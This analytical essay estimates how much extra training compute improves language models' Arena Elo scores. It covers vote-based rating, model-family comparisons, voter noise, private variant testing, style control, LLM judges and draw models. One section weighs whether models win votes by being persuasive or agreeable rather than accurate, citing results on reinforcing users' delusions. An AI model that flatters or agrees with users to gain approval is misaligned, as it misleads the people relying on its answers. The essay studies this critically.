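People can compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one, which takes the place of a match. Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, has collected such votes since 2023 and turns them into scores on the Elo scale. Plotting those scores against training compute should give an r for language models, as it did for Hex and Connect Four. But rival companies trained these models with different methods, not as part of a designed experiment, and many keep their compute secret. Most of the work in estimating r is therefore separating the effect of compute from everything else that improved at the same time.

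### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Each vote counts as one game. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company uses the Bradley-Terry model because it has a long record with paired comparisons, is quick to compute, and can account for other features of the answers.

Arena fits its scores to the whole record of votes, just as researchers fit ratings to a record of games. If there were only two models and one won 640 of 1,000 votes, the best-fitting gap would be 100 points. With hundreds of models, we can still compare the scores of two that were never paired, through the opponents they share.

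Chess federations update a player's rating after every game because players improve and decline. A released model usually stays the same, so old votes about it are as informative as new ones. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that game-by-game updating never converges to the models' true strengths. Fitting all the votes at once does converge, if true strengths exist, so it is the better starting point for estimating a slope.

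LMArena has published the software behind its leaderboard. The software adjusts for some models having far fewer votes than others, and it calculates a confidence interval for each score. It can also adjust for the style of an answer, which may win votes independently of its substance.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of another version of Gemini 4. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. By the Elo formula, the leader has an expected score of 51% against the runner-up and 55% against the fifteenth model. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, its expected score is only 78%.

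Gaps this small are hard to measure, because it would take nearly 10,000 head-to-head votes to reliably distinguish a 7-point lead from luck. On Arena's July 2026 board for business and finance prompts, Claude Opus 4.7's score had an interval of plus or minus 7 points after 9,222 votes, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had one of plus or minus 34 after only 326. Arena also uses these intervals to calculate the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, but its plausible ranks ran from first to tenth.

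### From scores to an exponent

Estimating r requires several models with known scores and known training compute, preferably built with the same methods. The models should also run in the same mode, because reasoning before answering can raise or lower a model's score. On the November board, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 7 points higher at its high reasoning setting than at its ordinary one. On the July business board, Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model scored 45 points lower with reasoning than without it, a larger difference than many developers get from several times the training compute.

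If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, its training compute is roughly

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to learn from it. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

Raw compute needs a correction for over-training. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Such a model is weaker than another developer could have made it with the same compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, correct for this by scaling each model's compute. One way to do so uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

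loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The formula predicts the model's loss. The corrected compute is the smallest amount of compute that could have reached the same loss with the best choice of N and D.

The Llama 3.1 models make a good worked example because Meta trained all three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens, and Pimpale and colleagues list the models' arena scores.

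| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Corrected compute (FLOP) | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1,176 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^24 | 1,248 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1,268 |

The correction halves the smallest model's compute and hardly changes that of the other two. This spreads the models further apart on the compute axis, which lowers the slope. A straight line through the three scores rises by 54 points per tenfold increase in raw compute and 48 per tenfold increase in corrected compute. Dividing by 400 gives an r of 0.14 without the correction and 0.12 with it.

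If r is 0.12, a model with twice the compute of its rival has an expected score of 52%, and one with ten times the compute has 57%. Both are well below the expected scores for any of the board games.

### Other models from the same family

Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes much of the confounding from differences in algorithms, but three Llama models are too few to show whether the slope is constant. The step from 8 to 70 billion parameters gives an r of 0.15, and the step from 70 to 405 billion gives only 0.07. Returns to compute may be diminishing, or Meta may have got less out of its largest model than it could have.

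The estimate for the last step also depends on the prompts. On the July business board, the gap between the 70B and 405B models was 27 points instead of 20, which raises r for that step to 0.09. Given the published intervals, the true gap could be between about 14 and 40 points.

Alibaba's Qwen models provide two more comparisons on the business board. Their names include the number of active parameters. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token. If Alibaba trained both models in a pair on the same amount of text, the ratio of their active parameters is also the ratio of their training compute.

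| Larger and smaller model | Ratio of compute | Score gap | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, July 2025 versions (22 and 3 billion active) | 7.3 | 35 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5 (17 and 3 billion active) | 5.7 | 41 | 0.14 |

These values agree with Llama's surprisingly well, given how rough they are. The confidence intervals alone allow values from about 0.07 to 0.17, and neither pair includes a correction for over-training.

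Family comparisons may also understate r. Developers often train a small model partly on the answers of a larger sibling, so the small model benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total, and the gap between the two shrinks. A rival without a large model to learn from would do worse. The comparison also holds post-training fixed, though a richer developer could spend more on that stage too. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text, such as teaching it to hold a conversation.

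### The yearly trend at the frontier

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast how well language models would perform as agents on tasks such as software development. They tested six methods on 38 models. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, such as the arena score, then used that to predict the benchmark score.

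The arena scores of frontier models lay close to a straight line against both the logarithm of compute and the release date, with each line accounting for at least 91% of the variation. But in tests on newer models than those used for the fit, forecasts that used compute and arena score did worse than forecasts that used release date and arena score.

A release date stands in for everything that improves from year to year, including compute, algorithms, training data and post-training, so this doesn't mean that time matters more than compute. If developers increase their compute by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises linearly with time, and a plot against log compute can be almost as straight as a plot against time even if compute contributes little. The fit's high R² is therefore weak evidence about the size of r.

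The frontier models in their data are all open-weight models (the developers published the trained parameters) from 2023 and 2024. A line fitted to their scores over time rises by about 159 points a year. A rough linear fit against corrected compute rises by about 55 points per tenfold increase, which gives an r of 0.14, close to the figures for Llama and Qwen.

### Dividing the yearly gain

The yearly figure can also be turned into an r if one knows how fast effective compute grew. Suppose that training compute multiplies by g each year and that better algorithms multiply its value by m. Then

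r = (Elo points gained per year / 400) / log₁₀(g × m)

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. If that growth produced the whole gain of 159 points, the slope would be 228 points per tenfold increase in compute, and r would be 0.57. This is almost exactly the exponent for Connect Four, but the agreement means little because the estimate assumes that algorithms made no progress.

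If algorithms tripled the value of compute each year, effective compute grew 15-fold a year and r falls to 0.34. If they multiplied it by six, effective compute grew 30-fold a year and r falls to 0.27. The factor of three is close to the 2.8 that Gundlach and colleagues used for their model of the frontier, while six is a more generous guess.

The 5-fold growth rate is as uncertain as the algorithmic gain. Epoch AI notes that the models trained with the most compute often aren't the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. But open-weight developers started far behind and caught up quickly. Meta's largest model in July 2023, Llama 2 70B, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which implies that Llama 3.1 405B used about 45 times as much compute a year later.

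| Yearly growth in training compute | r with no algorithmic gain | r with a 3-fold gain | r with a 6-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold (most state-of-the-art models after GPT-4) | 2.08 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 5-fold (largest training runs) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 45-fold (Meta's largest model, 2023 to 2024) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The bottom row is arguably the best match for the trend of 159 points a year, because both come from open-weight models. But it reflects only one company's growth over one year, which nobody could sustain for long. The top row's values are the least trustworthy, because they combine the scores of open-weight models with the compute of mostly closed ones.

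Every value in the table depends on strong assumptions. Better algorithms have to work like extra compute, and by the same factor at every scale. The slope has to be the same for small and large models. Arena's scale has to keep its meaning over time, despite changes in who votes and which prompts they choose. Finally, m has to include all progress that doesn't come from compute. If developers also got better at getting models to give the kind of answer that voters like, m is too small and r is too high.

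The estimate of m does appear to be too small. At 55 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 159 points a year would require effective compute to grow almost 800-fold a year. Even if training compute grew 45-fold, everything else would have to contribute a factor of 17, which is several times larger than the algorithmic gains in the table. Post-training probably accounts for much of the difference. Many of the open-weight models of early 2023 were the first their developers had trained for conversation, and there was a lot of easy progress to make.

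The trend has since slowed. The top text score at LMArena rose from 1,451 in October 2025 to 1,527 in November 2026, a gain of about 70 points a year. At the earlier rate of 159 points a year, it would have reached about 1,620. With 5-fold yearly growth in compute, r would be 0.25 if algorithms made no progress, 0.15 with a 3-fold yearly algorithmic gain and 0.12 with a 6-fold gain.

This comparison is rough, since Arena recalculates its scores as votes come in and has changed its methods. The slowdown could come from slower growth in compute, diminishing returns to compute, or voters being less able to tell good answers from slightly better ones. Only diminishing returns would mean that r has fallen for the underlying skill, though voters' difficulty in telling answers apart would lower r for votes.

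### GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 was close to a test of the effect of scale, because the model was trained on far more compute than GPT-4o. It was probably also much larger, since OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for it, compared with $5 for GPT-4o.

On the July 2026 business board, GPT-4.5 scored 1,426 and the original GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 1,322. OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for either model. Epoch AI notes that the company had usually raised training compute about 100-fold with each full generation, so half a generation suggests roughly a tenfold increase. The 104-point gap would then give an r of 0.26. If compute actually rose 5-fold, r would be 0.37, and if it rose 30-fold, r would be 0.18.

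But nine months separate the two releases, and in that time OpenAI improved its methods and kept revising the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The March 2025 revision, released a month after GPT-4.5, scored 1,452 on the business board, 130 points above the original and 26 above GPT-4.5. On the overall leaderboard of October 2025, GPT-4.5 had 1,441 points and the revised GPT-4o had 1,440. The extra compute therefore appears to have been quite valuable when GPT-4.5 is compared with the original GPT-4o, but it made no difference to the votes when the comparison is with the revised one.

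OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of what changed in those revisions, but a much larger model is unlikely, since OpenAI kept the name and offered the model to millions of people at the same time as GPT-4.5. OpenAI more probably improved the post-training. At the Llama family's slope, gaining 130 points through compute alone would take several hundred times as much compute.

The Llama models show a smaller version of the same effect. Llama 3.3 70B scored 1,304 on the business board, 17 points more than Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model with the same 70 billion parameters. That gain closed more than half of the gap between Llama 3.1 70B and Meta's 405-billion-parameter model.

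In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI believes used less training compute than GPT-4.5 yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to the post-training behind reasoning models. Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new post-training techniques then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

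On Arena's November 2026 board, GPT-4.5 is 96th and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting is 113th. On the business board they scored 1,426 and 1,412, a difference well within the margin of error. So GPT-4.5, the larger model, did at least as well in everyday conversation but worse at coding. An exponent calculated from this pair would be positive or negative depending on the task.

A negative value shouldn't be taken literally, because the exponents for Hex and Connect Four come from the best agents at each level of compute, and GPT-4.5 was no longer the best use of its compute once the new techniques existed. A developer with GPT-4.5's budget and GPT-5's methods would probably have beaten both models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't attempt this because experiments on such a large model would have taken too much time and compute, and it was under pressure from competitors to release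 something.

The comparison also changes if compute includes failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. By that measure, GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5, not less. Total compute may well be the better measure for a race between developers, since a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. But the total covers many models, and GPT-5's share of it is unknown.

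### Missing data

The best models on the leaderboard have the least public information about their training. All of the top 15 models in November 2026 came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, which do not publish those models' training compute. Fitting a slope for the current frontier would therefore require outside estimates of compute, and errors in those estimates tend to flatten the line. If the models' true compute typically varies by a factor of about 3 either side of the average, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 2, the fitted slope would be about a quarter too low.

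It is unclear how much compute to attribute to a model trained on another model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses a large model to write training data for a small one. Counting the large model's training could raise the small model's compute many times over, while leaving it out makes the small model seem to gain its skill with almost no compute. The same problem affects comparisons within a model family and between companies whose models learn from each other's published answers.

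Algorithmic progress is even harder to estimate. When the yearly gain is split between algorithms and compute, with compute growing 5-fold, raising the assumed algorithmic gain from 3-fold to 6-fold lowers r by about a fifth. And if much of this progress mainly helps large training runs, as the work cited by Fogelson and colleagues suggests, there is no single factor m and no unique way to divide the gain between algorithms and compute.

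Nine million votes make each score more precise, but the precision of the slope also depends on how many models there are and how widely their compute varies. Suppose ten models are spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, and differences in post-training scatter their true scores around the line with a standard deviation of 30 points. Even with unlimited votes, the 95% margin of error for r would be about ±0.09. Over a tenfold range it would be about ±0.17, which is larger than the estimate of r from the Llama family.

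We can also estimate r directly from the votes instead of the scores. In the ratio form, the log-odds that A beats B are r × ln(C_A / C_B), so r is the coefficient in a logistic regression of votes on the difference in log compute. LMArena has released data on about 140,000 votes that would suit this. But a standard regression would treat each vote as independent evidence about compute. A model with good post-training would win thousands of votes for that same reason, so the regression would give a far smaller margin of error than the data justify. The analysis would need to include a separate random error for each model, and the number of models would again limit its precision.

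A better experiment would resemble Neumann and Gros's. A developer would train perhaps ten models over a thousandfold range of compute, choosing the best model size for each compute budget. It would give them all equally careful post-training, without training any of them on another model's answers, and then enter them in the arena. The largest developers probably already train a similar series when they plan a new model, but they have no obvious reason to publish the results.

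### A range for r

For single votes between chatbots, an r between 0.1 and 0.35 is defensible. The lower end comes from the Llama and Qwen families, which have the best data on compute but may understate its effect because small models learn from large ones. The upper end comes from the yearly trend of 2023 and 2024, with 5-fold growth in compute and a 3-fold algorithmic gain. That method probably overstates r because it counts most of the progress in post-training as a return to compute. r would be 0.57 if compute accounted for all of the improvement, but the histories of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 make that very hard to believe.

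A slope of 0.2 is a reasonable choice if a single number is needed. A model with twice its rival's training compute would then have an expected score of 53%, and one with ten times the compute would have 61%. A model would need about 59,000 times its rival's compute to have an expected score of 90%. It would need about 530 times as much if the slope were 0.35, and over 3 billion times as much if the slope were 0.1, which is far beyond the range of any of the data.

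## How voters, prompts and model selection distort the leaderboard slope

The r of about 0.2 for chatbots reflects how people vote on Arena, which depends on more than the models' ability. Careless voters and easy prompts make the slope too flat, while private testing by large developers and replacing human voters with automated judges make it too steep.

### Votes cast at random

Some voters barely read the answers, or can't tell which is better, and choose more or less at random. Suppose that model A wins 70% of careful votes against model B, and that a fifth of all votes are coin flips. A's measured win rate is then

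0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

If a fifth of votes are coin flips, an Elo gap of 147 points shrinks to 115. Gaps between closely matched models shrink by about a fifth, and wider gaps shrink by a larger share. A true lead of 400 points would appear as a lead of about 270, and even a perfect model could win at most 90% of votes against a useless one.

If a fifth of Arena's votes are random, a measured r of 0.2 means that r for careful votes is about 0.25. Random voting alone could explain why chatbots have a lower exponent than Connect Four programs only if about 60% of votes were random.

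The true share of random votes is unknown, but it is probably well below that. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight language models judge pairs of answers that people had already voted on. When judge and voter both picked a winner, the judge closest to the voters agreed with them 77.5% of the time. A random vote agrees with any judge half the time, so at most 45% of these votes can have been random. At that limit, an r of 0.2 would rise to 0.38. The real correction should be much smaller, because the limit would be reached only if the judge never made a mistake and careful voters never disagreed.

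### Easy prompts and hard prompts

A prompt that both models answer equally well has the same effect as a careless voter. Suppose each prompt has a right answer, and people vote for the model that gets it right, or at random when both or neither do. A's expected score is then 50% plus half the difference between the models' success rates. In the table, A's odds of answering correctly are always twice B's.

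| Prompt | B's success rate | A's success rate | A's expected score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 51% | 8 |
| Medium | 50% | 67% | 58% | 58 |
| Very hard | 5% | 10% | 52% | 16 |

Easy prompts flatten the slope, and so do prompts that neither model can answer. The slope is steepest on prompts that the weaker model can answer about half the time.

Arena has ranked models separately on hard prompts since 2024. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) score each prompt on criteria such as complexity, problem-solving and the need for specialist knowledge. They found that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was about level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general but ranked much lower on the hard ones. LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, found a similar weakness in the larger Llama 3 70B, whose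 win rate against the strongest models fell quickly as prompts met more of the criteria (*What's up with Llama 3?*, 2024).

These results suggest that harder subjects spread models further apart, but Arena's current scores don't consistently show this. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led IBM's Granite 4.1 8B by 222 points on the overall board, but the gap was only 197 points on software and IT prompts. Granite may be better at software than at general conversation.

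Coding gives the opposite result for another pair. Claude Opus 4.7 led Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro by 46 points on the May 2026 coding board of Arena (2026) and by 35 points on the overall board in November. The comparison is rough because the boards are six months apart and may use different reasoning settings.

The choice of prompts can reverse the order of two models, which also reverses the sign of an r calculated from them. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Arena's creative writing board with 1,525 points but is eighth on the overall board, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

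The exponent therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the models. If r were 0.4 on a third of prompts and 0.1 on the rest, the overall r would be about 0.2. If the share of the first kind rose to half, the overall r would rise to about 0.25 without any change in the models. The mix does change. In a July 2025 release of voting data, Arena counted about a third of prompts as hard and reported a substantial increase in both hard prompts and coding.

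### Testing many variants in private

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the best-known criticism of the leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They analysed 2 million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had entered many unreleased variants of a model under false names and could then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

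Picking the highest-scoring of several variants raises the score because the winner may have had lucky votes, and because voters may actually prefer it.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. They also entered two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

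They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to real Arena scores. LMArena estimates that a developer that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. With 3,000 votes, chance shifts a score by about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would typically score about 14 points too high.

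New votes don't remove the second kind of gain, because voters continue to prefer the chosen variant. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if the variant voters like best is also the most capable, but if it is only the most pleasing, its score overstates its ability for as long as it stays on the leaderboard.

Private testing steepens the apparent return to compute if developers with more compute test more variants. Suppose that variants of a model differ by a standard deviation of 20 points in their appeal to voters. The best of ten is then typically 31 points above average. If a small developer tests one variant and a developer with ten times the compute tests ten, a true slope of 50 points per tenfold increase in compute would look like 81, and r would rise from 0.13 to 0.20. The effect weakens as the number of variants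 grows, since going from 10 to 100 adds only another 19 points.

Some of that extra slope reflects a real advantage of richer developers, who can try more ideas because they have more staff and chips. But that advantage doesn't come from the compute used to train the model on the leaderboard. Variants of a model often share an expensive pre-training run and differ only in the cheaper stage after it, so a small developer could also test several if it knew that Arena allowed this.

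It is disputed whether all developers knew. LMArena points out that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as LMArena's system can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 votes cast after its release. This should remove most of the luck from published scores, but developers should still keep the full gain from choosing the variant that voters like best.

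Llama 4 is an extreme case. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Arena as saying that Meta had entered a version customized for human preference and should have made this clearer. He also quotes a later interview in which Mark Zuckerberg said that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. In November 2026, Arena ranked the released Llama 4 Maverick 260th, below the older Llama 3.1 405B. Fitting a slope to the customized version's score would have overstated the effect of Meta's compute, because part of that score came from tuning for voters.

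### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers can also use Arena's data for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers that host their own models see every prompt sent to those models, while developers whose models run on another company's servers often have to rely on public data or request a 20% sample.

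To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, equivalent to about 200 Elo points. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show that scores from human voters would rise as much. That objection is fair, but a developer that knows what voters tend to ask should still gain something. Since the developers with the most data are also among those with the most compute, this probably steepens the slope too.

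The way Arena retires models may have the opposite effect. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects the prompts people sent while it was active. If those prompts were easier than today's, the gaps between older models are too small, which flattens the lower end of the slope.

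Comparing models within one developer's family, such as Llama 3.1, avoids most of these problems. The developer has the same access to data for every model size, although it may still test more variants of its largest model.

### Adjusting for style

Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (A's skill − B's skill) + g × (A's style − B's style)

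Here style is a measurable feature of an answer, such as its length, and g is how strongly voters respond to it. The software estimates g and the skills together, then reports only the skills.

Style control changes a model's score more when its style differs more from its rivals'. If an answer wins 55% of votes against an equally good one half as long, the extra length is worth 35 Elo points. At an r of 0.2, a model with ten times its rival's compute is 80 points ahead. If it also writes answers twice as long, 35 of those points come from length, and style control would lower r to 0.11.

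If larger models write longer answers, a slope estimated without style control is too steep. It is too flat if developers of small models make up for weaker content with length and formatting. But style control can overcorrect. A more capable model may write a longer answer because it covers more of the question, and removing the effect of length then also removes part of the real return to compute.

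Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, with and without style control for text, so researchers could fit the slope both ways. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. If large models are slower and voters dislike waiting, a slope without this adjustment is too flat.

### Whether voters reward persuasion over correctness

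Style control can't remove the effect of traits it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone or a habit of agreeing with the user. Some of the recent rise in scores might therefore come from models becoming more persuasive rather than more accurate.

The main evidence is that frontier models in mid-2025 scored above the earlier trend of 159 points a year. The trend predicted about 1,406 for GPT-5, which reached 1,442 at its high reasoning setting. DeepSeek R1 was 43 points above the trend and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 71 points above it. Both DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly on Spiral-Bench, a test of how readily a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. We would expect that result if they were winning votes by being agreeable.

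Several less worrying explanations are possible. The trend was based on a small number of models, so the straight line may have been wrong from the start. Developers had begun to release reasoning models, which may have followed a steeper trend. Arena had also changed its methods and split its leaderboard into categories. All the frontier models of the time seem to have been above the trend, not only those that did badly on honesty tests, which makes a general cause more likely.

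A change in prompts could also have produced the whole excess. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the company fixes the old model Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points and scores other models relative to it. The trend predicted that GPT-5 would score 292 points above Mixtral. If harder prompts had widened every gap by 12%, GPT-5 would have gained about 35 points without becoming any more persuasive.

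Top scores have risen much more slowly since late 2025, so the excess has become a shortfall. Persuasion may still raise particular models' scores, but there is no longer an unexplained surge to attribute to it.

If persuasiveness grows with compute, votes exaggerate how much compute improves correctness, and the slope is too steep. If persuasiveness comes mainly from post-training, it scatters scores around the line and inflates the yearly trend, but needn't change the slope much. The best test would be to compare slopes on prompts whose answers can be checked. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an Alignment Index from October 2026, which covers false attribution and deceptive completion separately from preference votes. Researchers could use it to check whether models that win more votes also mislead people more.

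### Language models as judges

Because human votes are slow and expensive to collect, many leaderboards use a language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change a score substantially. Kargi and Salinas note that on ArenaHard, Gemini 2.5's win rate is 79% with one judge and 49% with another. That difference equals about 236 Elo points, more than the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B on Arena's overall board.

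Kargi and Salinas tested their eight judges on about 25,000 pairs of answers each, from 55 models that people had already rated. The judges mostly ranked the models in the right order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the Elo ratings they produced were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, depending on the judge. All eight tended to underrate weak models and overrate strong ones, which makes the slope too steep.

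The cause appears to be that a tiny preference counts as a full win. Each judge marked both answers out of ten. The marks typically differed by only 0.6 between two of the strongest models, compared with 1.5 between a strong model and a weak one. The standard method ignores the size of the difference and records a win in both cases.

Suppose model A's answer is slightly better than model B's on 70% of prompts and slightly worse on the rest, and human voters identify the better answer 75% of the time. A would then win 60% of the votes, for a lead of 70 Elo points. With a judge that always identifies the better answer, A would win 70% and lead by 147 points, which roughly doubles r.

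Such a judge removes the noise that careless voters add, so its r is too high for predicting human votes but could be closer to the truth about which answers are better. Real judges are less reliable because they also tend to favour answers that resemble their own.

Kargi and Salinas corrected the scale by replacing each win or loss with a probability. They used human votes to estimate the probability that people prefer an answer, given the difference in marks, and then fitted the Elo ratings to those probabilities. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points for models left out of the calibration.

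That is accurate enough to be useful for measuring r. If the judge's remaining errors are independent of the models' compute, they would widen the margin of error only from about ±0.09 to ±0.11 in the earlier example of ten models spread over a hundredfold range of compute. A developer could therefore run a controlled scaling experiment without collecting new human votes, if the calibration also holds for its models.

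## How draws, ties and skill ceilings lower the measured exponent

Strong chess programs draw most of their games with each other, about a third of Arena's votes go to neither model, and the best Hex agents already play perfectly. Each of these shrinks the Elo gap between two rivals and so lowers the r calculated from it, but they have different implications for a race. A chess program that draws 90% of its games may still win nearly all the others, and a tied vote may only mean that the question was easy. An agent that plays perfectly, however, gains nothing from more compute, so its r really is zero.

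### Adding draws to the Bradley-Terry formula

Elo counts a draw as half a win. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry formula to make the draw a separate outcome. If A and B are the two players' strengths, then

probability that A wins = A / (A + B + ν√(AB))

probability of a draw = ν√(AB) / (A + B + ν√(AB))

The constant ν sets how common draws are. Two equal players draw ν/(2 + ν) of their games, so if they draw 60% of the time, ν is 3.

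Suppose A has strength 2 and B has strength 1. The denominator is then 2 + 1 + 4.24 = 7.24, so A wins 28% of games, loses 14% and draws 59%. A wins two out of every three games that have a winner, but its expected score is 57%, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 48 points. Without draws, A's expected score would be 67% and its lead would be 120 points. If strength were proportional to compute, the true r would be 1, but an Elo plot would give 0.40.

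For rivals who are fairly close in strength, the reduction follows a simple rule:

r from expected scores ≈ r from decisive games × share of games that are decisive

A decisive game is one that somebody wins. The rule holds because a player's expected score exceeds 50% by half the difference between its share of wins and its share of losses. If 60% of games are draws, that difference is 40% of what it would be with no draws and the same ratio of wins to losses. The rule doesn't depend on Davidson's formula or any other model of draws.

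If draws alone explained why r is 1.25 in Hex, which has no draws, but only 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago, evenly matched agents in those two games would have to draw about 56% of the time. That seems far too often, because the first player wins both games with perfect play, so every draw requires a mistake. Draws may account for part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

The main alternative to Davidson's formula is older. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that a player wins only if it outperforms its opponent by some minimum margin:

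probability that A wins = A / (A + cB)

probability that B wins = B / (B + cA)

The remaining games are draws, and c is 1 if there are none. If equally matched players draw 60% of their games, c is 4. A player twice as strong as its opponent then wins 33% of games and loses 11%, so its odds in decisive games are 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. "Twice the strength" means different things in the two formulas, so strengths from one can't be used in the other.

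The table compares them fairly by setting both so that equally strong programs draw 60% of their games and a program with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the games that aren't drawn.

| Lead in compute | Elo gap without draws | Elo gap, Davidson | Elo gap, Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 120 | 48 | 49 |
| 10 times | 400 | 164 | 172 |
| 100 times | 800 | 343 | 386 |
| 1,000 times | 1,200 | 534 | 626 |

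The choice between the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas makes little difference up to a tenfold lead. Beyond that, the gaps grow faster under Rao-Kupper, because under Davidson's formula a much weaker player still draws far more often than it wins.

### What a draw means in a race

Economists have built draws into contest success functions too. Hao Jia, a co-author of the survey *Contest Functions*, derived one in 2012 that has the same form as Rao and Kupper's, with effort raised to the power r in place of strength. It assumes that a small difference in performance isn't enough to settle the contest. An earlier function, which Pavlo Blavatskyy derived from axioms in 2010, works differently:

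probability that A wins = A^r / (1 + A^r + B^r)

probability of a draw = 1 / (1 + A^r + B^r)

In this model, the chance of a draw falls toward zero as the contestants put in more effort. If r is 1 and the efforts are 2 and 1, a quarter of contests have no winner. If the efforts are 20 and 10, only 3% have no winner. The model suits a prize that nobody wins until someone has made enough effort, such as a technical breakthrough, but not chess, where draws become more common as both players improve.

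In both functions, a draw is an outcome in which neither side wins. What follows a draw depends on the contest and can change r a great deal. Davidson's example, in which equal opponents draw 60% of the time, again serves as an illustration.

| After a draw | A's chance or share if equal | If A is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals play again until one wins | 50% | 67% |
| They split the prize | 50% | 57% |
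| Nobody gets the prize | 20% | 28% |
| A already holds the prize and keeps it | 80% | 86% |

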